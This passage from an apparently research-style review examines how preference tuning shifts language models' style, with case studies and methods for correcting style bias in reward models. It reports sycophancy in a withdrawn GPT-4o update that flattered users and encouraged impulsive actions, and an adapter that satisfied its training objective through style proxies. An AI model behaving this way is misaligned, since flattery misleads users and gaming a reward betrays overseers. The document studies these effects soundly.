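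*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists open checkpoints of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from after SFT and after DPO, and of Zephyr from before and after its preference stage. Researchers can use these to carry out the first four steps without training a model. The fifth step is still needed because comparisons between existing checkpoints are observational and do not isolate the effect of one training objective. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the same caution about its own comparison of OLMo 2 checkpoints.

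The comparison should use named features, because embedding similarity measures style poorly. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate how similar the two responses in each of 90 pairs were in form. The ratings had a non-significant correlation of 0.14 with embedding similarity, and a correlation of 0.59 with a measure of whether both responses used lists. A model could therefore switch from prose to lists with little change in its average embedding similarity to the earlier version.

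### How a slight preference can become a large shift

In reinforcement learning from preferences, developers usually reward a model for high-scoring responses and penalise it for moving away from its starting point. If training reached the ideal balance, the probability of a response would be

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(R / β)

where R is the response's score and β is the weight of the penalty. DPO aims at the same solution without computing R separately.

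In PRISM, the more formal reply won about 54.5% of the time with length held constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.545 / 0.455), or 0.18. Suppose a model writes half of its replies formally before training, and every formal reply scores 0.18 higher than every casual one. With β at 1, the formal share rises to 54.5%, the same as the raters' preference rate. With β at 0.1, the odds of a formal reply rise by a factor of e^1.8, or about 6, and the formal share reaches 86%. With β at 0.05, it reaches 97%.

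Real training stops short of this solution, and a reward model may over- or underestimate the preference. Even so, the arithmetic shows that a preference few raters would notice in themselves can produce a nearly uniform style, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much raters care. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) cites earlier work in which subtle differences in preference for bold type and emojis led to substantial differences in model behaviour.

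### Style features in preference optimisation

Most preference-tuning methods change weights throughout a model, which makes it hard to see what the model has learned. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) left two Gemma 2 chat models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) unchanged and trained a small add-on network, called an adapter, to strengthen or weaken SAE features at one layer. They could then switch off the adapter's changes to one category of features and see how much worse the model met the training objective.

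They trained it with SimPO, a form of preference tuning related to DPO. If c and r are the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, the loss with their settings is

loss = −log σ(10(c − r) − 5)

A model that gives both responses the same average has a loss of 5.01, and the loss falls as the chosen response's average rises relative to the other's.

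A language model used the features' descriptions to sort them into two overlapping categories. "Style" covers the form of a text, such as punctuation and lists. "Alignment" covers concepts such as ethics, safety and honesty.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
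| Changes to style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Switching off the style changes undid 58% of the adapter's improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one, compared with 1% and 6% for the alignment changes. Without the style changes, the smaller model's loss was close to 5.01, the loss of a model with no preference between the responses. The adapter also raised style features' share of active features by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and lowered alignment features' share by 44% and 54%.

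Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter uses presentation as a proxy for quality. The result is direct evidence that an optimiser can use style features to satisfy a preference objective. It is much weaker evidence about tone, because their style category consists mostly of formatting, punctuation, capitalisation and length, and markers of formal or informal language are only one of many items. Flattery and evasiveness belong to the alignment category. The adapter could therefore have relied on formatting features and ignored formality, or made replies more flattering through the few changes to alignment features that mattered.

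The language model that sorted the features also missed most of the style features, finding only 23 of the 67 that a person marked in a sample of 300 from the 9B model. Many style features were probably still active when "style" was off, so the 21% may be too low. The missed features also complicate another test, which trained new adapters that could not use the features labeled as style. The larger model still reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as before, while the smaller one reached only 3.90. Either the larger model could satisfy the preferences without style features, or it used some that the sorting had missed.

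The preferences used in this experiment came from AI, not human raters. The researchers used a version of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, with labels from ArmoRM, one of the reward models in which Nadaf found a slight preference for formality. The experiment therefore shows the effect of optimising for a reward model's preferences.

The adapter also made the models' open-ended writing much worse. In AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares answers, the larger model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. One printed answer from the smaller model runs its words together without spaces. A low loss on existing pairs therefore did not mean that the model wrote in a style people prefer. The adapter also reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.7% to zero, whereas accuracy was 77.8% after ordinary SimPO training of the whole 9B model. The adapter may therefore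 exaggerate any effect that ordinary preference tuning has on style.

### Words that became more common after tuning

Juzek and Ward compared the writing of a base model, Llama 3.2-3B Base, with that of its tuned version, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct. They gave each model the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020 and had it continue the text, which produced more than two million words per model. The table shows some of the largest increases.

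| Word | Uses per million words, Base | Uses per million words, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |

The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those more often than they appear in the human-written abstracts. Several are formal words, so this looks like a shift in register. However, every prompt was a scientific abstract, which calls for formal writing anyway.

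To test whether people's preferences could explain the shift, the researchers had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts. They selected 30 pairs of versions that were nearly equal in length, but in which one used far more of the words that had become more common. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, to choose between the paired versions. After excluding people who failed attention checks, answered too few questions or read too quickly, they had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

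A preference of this size could produce a large shift if training amplified it, but the evidence that it exists is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made about 19 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between items, but its reported z-value of 33.2 compares the winning share with zero instead of 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the winning share of 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

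"Nuanced" was the word whose use grew most, and it also did worst with participants. The word-heavy version won 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward, who did not plan this comparison, suggest that participants may have noticed the word and disliked it. If the pattern is real, it goes against the idea that the features raters reward are the ones that become more common.

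Llama Instruct also differs from Llama Base in ways other than preference tuning, such as the instruction tuning, tool use and safety training that Juzek and Ward mention. They consider human feedback the most plausible cause because none of the others was known to make models overuse words, but they couldn't test this without a checkpoint from between the training stages.

Explanations of the phrase pattern "not X, but Y" have a similar gap. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) names RLHF as probably the decisive source of its overuse, but calls this attribution inferential because the measurements compare human writing with tuned models and include no base model. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts such a construction in Mandarin. Twelve open checkpoints of about 7 to 8 billion parameters used it 0–1.41 times per 10,000 characters, ten of them less than 0.5 times. The rate was 0.94 in human writing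 and 2.38–8.68 in models available through commercial interfaces. The twelve included Tülu and OLMo checkpoints trained with DPO, so preference tuning does not always lead to overuse. The commercial models may overuse the construction because of different preference data or something else in their training.

### Supervised examples and text from other models

Supervised training can change a model's tone without any preference labels. Ibrahim and colleagues made five models warmer by training them to imitate warm rewrites. A developer whose example answers are formal and full of headings should expect the model to pick up that style before preference tuning begins.

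Work that follows open models through training suggests that much of the change happens at this point. Qiu and colleagues traced two training pipelines with 25 measures of content and form. Conventions specific to each model emerged during SFT, and preference tuning then reshaped some of them. Later stages increased some differences between models in structure, wording and formatting, and reduced others.

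*The One-Word Census* (2026) reports a similar pattern for word choice. The researchers asked each checkpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, 20 times each, and compared the answers with those of 105 other language models. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave those models' most common answer 23% of the time, and 54% after SFT. SFT also caused the largest shift towards the other models' answers in OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. One-word answers have little tone, but the result weakens the assumption that shared habits of wording must come from human feedback.

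SFT also uses far more data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which studies how sycophancy emerges in training, reports that OLMo 3 7B was trained twice on 2.15 million supervised examples and once on 260,000 preference pairs. If a pair counts as one example, SFT used about 17 times as many examples. That gives SFT more opportunity to set the style, though a preference pair may change a particular feature more efficiently because it contrasts two responses.

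The examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often come from other chat models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 generated part of OLMo 3 Instruct's SFT data, and that GPT models judged some of its preference pairs. If OLMo writes like ChatGPT after SFT, it may have learned the style by imitation. But OpenAI's use of human feedback could have shaped that style, so raters' preferences could pass from one company's model to another's without the second company collecting any ratings. A shift during OLMo's own preference stage could also reflect an LLM judge's preferences, which in MultiPref favoured formal language more than people's did.

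The OLMo 3 release offers one way to separate these causes, because it includes models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Any change of tone in a version rewarded only for working code can't come from supervised answers or raters' choices. An analyst could compare the formality of those models with that of the base model and use the difference as a baseline.

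Qiu and colleagues compared five model families across releases from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed significantly. If raters everywhere had much the same taste and it drove most of the drift, models from different companies should have come to write more alike. Responses from the same model did become more alike, on 17 of 22 measures. Among 18 current models, the way responses open and close was the most distinctive measure. Two models' openings to the same prompt were nearly as different as openings taken at random from the whole collection.

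Openings and closings, such as the "Sure" in the casual rice reply, carry much of a reply's tone. Their variety suggests that they depend more on each company's own data and choices than on a taste shared by all raters. But companies may hire different raters, so preference tuning could still be the cause within each company. Findeis and colleagues found that, over successive versions, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models converged in how much they compliment the user but still differed clearly in their use of bold and italics.

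### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies rarely release the checkpoints or preference data behind their commercial models, so evidence about those models comes mainly from the companies' own reports. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that weekend to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

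OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with several other changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

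The company is more tentative about the cause. In what it calls an early assessment, it says that each change may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. The post gives no results from training the update without the thumbs signal, which would show how much of the shift came from users' ratings.

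OpenAI may also have aimed for a friendlier manner and overshot. Its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update included adjustments meant to improve the model's default personality. The same post says the company relied too much on short-term feedback, which fits either explanation.

The case shows that users' approval of a model before release is a poor safeguard against this kind of drift. If users' ratings helped create the agreeable manner, similar users would tend to approve of it in testing. The case is less useful as evidence about tone alone, because when a model endorses an impulsive plan, its advice has changed as well as its warmth.

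### Goblins in OpenAI's models

The best-documented case concerns a much smaller feature, the use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to do this so often. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT then let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, they had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as other replies. The instruction to be playful could explain part of this gap.

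OpenAI next compared training outputs that mentioned these creatures with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, the words became more common with the Nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion without it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 30 per 10,000 replies with the prompt, they might rise from 1 to 3 without it.

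These observations meet two of the criteria for drift caused by a reward, because the reward favoured the feature and the feature grew while the reward was in use. Comparing answers to the same task also rules out differences between tasks as an explanation. But answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful overall, and the reward could have favoured the playfulness. Adding the word "goblin" to an otherwise unchanged answer would test whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI doesn't report that test or the size of the difference in reward.

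OpenAI concludes that the habit spread to ordinary replies from the Nerdy training, though this is partly inference. It also describes a feedback loop: the rewarded model writes answers with creatures in them, some of those answers become supervised examples, and later models learn the habit by imitation. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", so the model could have learned the habit this way. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the explanation. In the post, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from the supervised examples and how much from the reward.

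OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures such as goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Removing the personality's prompt could have caused that fall on its own. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. It then added an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid goblins, so an analyst who tested GPT-5.5 only through that tool would underestimate how far the model's habits had drifted.

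The goblin case is good evidence that a reward for a persona can change a model's style outside the setting where the reward applies. It isn't evidence about what people prefer, because the reward was meant to produce a personality that OpenAI had designed, and the post doesn't say whether human ratings contributed to the reward.

### The arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, an experimental version was on Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes make up LMArena's data. Some users noticed that it wrote differently from the public version. The arena later published responses from the experimental version, and Findeis and colleagues generated the public version's answers to the same prompts.

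The arena version had a strength of 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for using more bold and italics, and 0.95 for a more enthusiastic tone. A strength of 0.95 means that the arena version gave the more enthusiastic response in at least 97.5% of the pairs where the annotator saw a difference. It also used more personal pronouns and engaged more actively with the user.

If Meta shaped this version to win votes, its traits should match those the arena's voters reward. The next table gives the strengths of five traits that Findeis and colleagues measured in both settings.

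| Trait | Association with arena votes in 2024 | Arena version compared with public version |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.75 |
| More formal language | 0.03 | −0.37 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Four of the five traits have the same sign in both columns. But verbosity and conciseness are nearly opposites, so they count as one match, and the difference in acknowledging uncertainty is tiny. The signs differ for formality, as the arena version is less formal but voters slightly favoured formal language before any control for length. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's voters like an informal, expressive tone, which fits the arena version better.

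The comparison shows that the two versions had very different styles. It can't show how the arena version got its style, because Findeis and colleagues had only its published responses. Meta could have trained it on similar votes, fine-tuned it on enthusiastic examples or given it a different system prompt, and any of these could produce such responses. The public version is also a separate release, and the data don't show that one version is a later stage of the other. To attribute the difference to preference tuning, an analyst would need the arena version's system prompt, a checkpoint from just before its preference stage and the preference data Meta used.

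## Correcting for a feature once it is known

If a model can win votes through its manner, the simplest correction is to adjust the scores without changing the votes or the model. A developer can also relabel training pairs, edit the reward model, or let users choose a style. Each of these can remove something useful along with the unwanted preference.

### Adjusting the score

A leaderboard such as LMArena's gives each model a single rating based on all its votes. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoArena*, set out the usual arithmetic for a leaderboard of models that work out where a photograph comes from. They fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once and put the results on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

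P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the models' ratings. A lead of 70 points means an expected win rate of 60%.

Style control, the adjustment that LMArena uses for formatting, adds the differences in style to this regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

The s values are the models' strengths, and each d is the difference between the two responses in a feature such as word count or number of headings. Each γ measures how strongly that difference predicts votes. The leaderboard ranks models by s alone to estimate how often each would win if the measured style features were equal. An analyst can add sentiment or formality as another d.

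Suppose model M always writes formally, model N always writes casually, and M wins 60% of the votes between them. M's lead is 0.41 in log-odds, or 70 rating points. If formality accounts for 0.30 of that, the adjusted lead is about 18 points, and M should win 53% of votes at equal formality. The regression can estimate the 0.30 only if some models vary their register, because otherwise it can't separate an effect of formality from a difference in strength.

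The adjustment can also remove real quality. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and being correct adds 2 to a reply's score. Formal replies are correct 90% of the time and casual ones 75%, with errors occurring independently. Formal replies win 56% of votes against casual ones. Because the regression has no measure of accuracy, it gives formality a weight of 0.23. An always-formal model would lose 40 points of its lead over an always-casual one, although those points came from making fewer errors. Style can also be useful in itself, as when a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow. Publishing the ranking with and without the adjustment lets readers see how much depends on it.

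Developers can correct a reward model's scores in a similar way. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested two existing corrections for length. One subtracts 0.001 from the score per character, so a reply that is 500 characters longer loses 0.5 more. The other uses local regression to estimate the part of the score that varies with length, and subtracts it.

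The table gives the accuracy of two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In easy cases the correct response has the more elaborate style, in normal cases the styles match, and in hard cases the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
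|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM | Local regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |

A reward model unaffected by style would be about equally accurate in all three columns. Correction should therefore lower accuracy somewhat on easy cases, where the uncorrected model gets part of its accuracy from style. Local regression almost equalised GRM's results but overcorrected FsfairX, which then scored 20 points higher on hard cases than on easy ones, in effect favouring plain responses.

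Shinoda and colleagues also used the scores to label preference pairs and trained a Llama 3 model on them with DPO. With the FsfairX reward model, the fixed penalty shortened the trained model's answers by about a fifth. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.8% to 44.0%, but its ordinary win rate fell from 49.7% to 46.9%. Whether the shorter answers are better depends on how useful the lost text was.

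### Relabelling and reweighting the pairs

A developer who thinks some labels are wrong can change them before training. Movva and colleagues did this with LMArena's votes against refusals. They swapped the labels on the pairs where one response most clearly refused, since the voter had often preferred an unsafe answer. They then trained a reward model on the relabelled data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which includes tests of safety, maths and instruction following.

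Without the swaps, the reward model scored 8.9% on safety, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on everything else stayed within the original model's margin of error.

The researchers also recalculated LMArena's ratings with the swapped labels. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five ranks.

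This is good evidence that a learned feature can locate labels worth changing, but it concerns refusals, not tone. A developer can decide as a matter of policy that a vote for a dangerous answer is wrong, but a vote for the formal rice reply is not wrong in that sense. Swapping it would train the reward model to score casual replies higher. If formal replies win 5,450 of 10,000 pairs, swapping 450 of those wins balances the data, but swapping 1,000 creates a preference for casual replies. And if a formal reply won because its facts were right, the swapped label rewards an error. Limiting the swaps to pairs with equivalent content would avoid this.

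Reweighting is less abrupt, because each pair can count for a little more or less. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted 74,508 pairs used to train a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They made many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If a pair's loss and the loss on RM-Bench's hard cases rise and fall together across the copies, giving that pair more weight should reduce the loss on hard cases. They calculated the weights that should raise the loss on easy cases and lower it on the others. The weight was negative for 5.3% of pairs, so they swapped the labels in those pairs.

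The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after retraining. The method in the second row uses weights based only on the difference in length. The method in the last row sets separate targets for easy, normal and hard cases in five subject areas.

| Reweighting | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets, single run | −13.6 | −1.3 | +12.2 | −1.5 |
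| Length only, single run | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |
| Three targets, average of five runs | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Fifteen targets, average of five runs | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |

The length-only weights overcorrected, leaving the model with 72.0% accuracy on hard cases and 46.3% on easy ones. Wang and colleagues matched the scale of these weights to their own method and did not tune them, so a milder version might do better.

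Results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages do not show. With three targets, accuracy on hard cases rose by 36.0 points for chat but only 0.3 for code. The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where accuracy on the easy version of the cases fell by 44.1 points.

Wang and colleagues traced most of that loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half its length. The method had reduced their weight to 0.27 on average, as if length were the reason the full answers won. Restoring those weights to 1 cut the loss to 13.3 points and kept the gain on hard cases. A correction for warmth could cause similar damage if warm replies in the training data also tend to be the helpful ones.

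Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours of GPU time, before any retraining. The same weights worked for smaller and larger Gemma models, with gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points on hard cases, but added only 2.8 points for a Llama model. The tests are not fully independent, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

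### Editing the reward model

Editing a trained reward model avoids the cost of retraining it. A simple edit removes a direction from the model's last internal state. If h is the state and v is a direction of length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

In the earlier three-number example, the formal reply was at 0.2 along the formality direction and the casual reply was at −1.3. The edit moves both to 0.

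Changing the scoring layer can have the same effect. Suppose its weights are w = (0.5, 1.0, 0) and the direction for formality is v = (0.6, 0, −0.8), so w·v is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3v from w gives new weights of (0.32, 1.0, 0.24). Steering a reply by 2v, which raised its score by 0.6 under the original weights, now changes it by 0.38 − 0.38 = 0. Other differences between replies still affect the score, including any part of formality that v misses.

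Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed such directions from five reward models. They found the direction for confidence, an aspect of tone, by comparing answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated directly. Before the edit, all five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

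The edit reduced this bias in every model. Afterwards, the models still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they ranked the correct answer first, but scored hedged answers higher where they did not. This is better than a general preference for hedging, because the reward for confidence now depends on whether the model can identify the correct answer.

Removing a single direction also worked for length and answer order, but not for sycophancy or a preference for particular models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues did not test formality, which may be as hard to remove as a model's writing style because both affect the whole reply.

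Several newer reward models have also been found to penalise long answers. These models were worse at choosing a correct maths solution over a wrong one when the correct solution was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and may have overcorrected. An analyst should therefore measure the direction of a bias before correcting it.

*BiasReducer* edits the scoring layer and chooses the edits separately for each new dataset. Its list of attributes includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis, but not formality. It ranks attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how much the edit would change the scores. Because it doesn't use the preference labels, it can't distinguish attributes that reflect bias from those that reflect quality on that dataset. A limit on the loss of accuracy in separate validation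 data gives some protection against removing quality.

Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard cases. The main results omit the easy cases, so they don't show whether accuracy fell there. On a set of arena votes selected for conflicts with style, accuracy rose by 18.0 points, but only to 50.8%, which is about chance.

Results are more encouraging when the edited reward model is used to train another model. *BiasReducer* trained Qwen3-4B once with the original reward model and once with the edited version. The original lengthened Qwen's answers from 274 to 331 words, and the edited version lengthened them to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited version. For a small Llama model, quality was nearly the same with either version (4.02 and 4.01), and the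 edited one produced less sycophancy.

Shinoda and colleagues edited individual neurons instead. They identified neurons whose activity rose or fell with five features, including length, bold type and exclamation marks, and held each one at its median activity. This changed fewer than 2% of the neurons and had little effect on accuracy. GRM gained 1.9 points on hard cases and lost 0.5 on easy ones, while FsfairX lost 0.8 on hard cases and gained 0.5 on easy ones.

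Exclamation marks are the feature closest to tone. On pairs where the better response had fewer of them, the correction raised FsfairX's accuracy from 71.1% to 72.2% and didn't change GRM's. These percentages fit a test of 97 pairs, in which case the gain would be one pair.

### Letting users choose

All of these corrections give every user the same reward model. If users want different things, a developer can learn a separate preference for each user. Movva and colleagues tried this with the most divisive feature in Community Alignment, the use of prose instead of lists. They fitted a general model to the raters who had labelled the fewest conversations. For each remaining rater, they used up to 16 conversations to estimate a personal coefficient for that feature, starting from the general value.

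Suppose the general coefficient is −0.37, with a spread of 0.42 between raters, and the estimate from one rater's own choices is +0.40. With few conversations, that estimate might have a standard error of 0.80. Weighting the two values by their precision gives −0.20, so the model still predicts that this rater prefers lists. If more conversations reduce the standard error to 0.30, the weighted value is +0.14, and the model predicts that the rater prefers prose.

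Using 16 conversations from each rater to personalise this feature improved the AUC on the raters' other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small partly because few pairs differ in the feature. When only a few conversations were used, choosing the pairs that differed most in layout worked better than choosing pairs at random.

Movva and colleagues limited personalisation to layout because learning every preference could reinforce a user's political views. Personalising formality would be similarly low-risk, but personalising agreement with the user would not. Testing personalised formality would require a dataset whose responses vary in formality. Letting users set a default register may also be simpler than estimating their taste from past choices.

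### Choosing a correction

The earlier tests for telling taste from quality determine which row of this table applies.

| Judgement | Example | Suitable correction | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste that varies between readers | Formal or casual wording of the same advice | Let users choose, and balance the training pairs so that the reward favours neither | Whether users keep their choice, and whether they notice errors equally well in both versions |
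| Taste that most readers share | Polished wording that adds no information | Keep it as the default, but adjust the score so that training doesn't exaggerate it | Accuracy when the better answer has the style and when the worse one does |
| Quality | Wording that makes instructions easier to follow | Leave the reward alone, and show leaderboard results without style control | Whether readers understand and use the advice better |
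| Mixed | Confident or warm wording | Use rewrites with the same content to find the part due to manner, then edit the reward model or reweight the pairs; relabel only where manner beat a better answer | Accuracy by subject, refusals of harmless requests, and signs of overcorrection |
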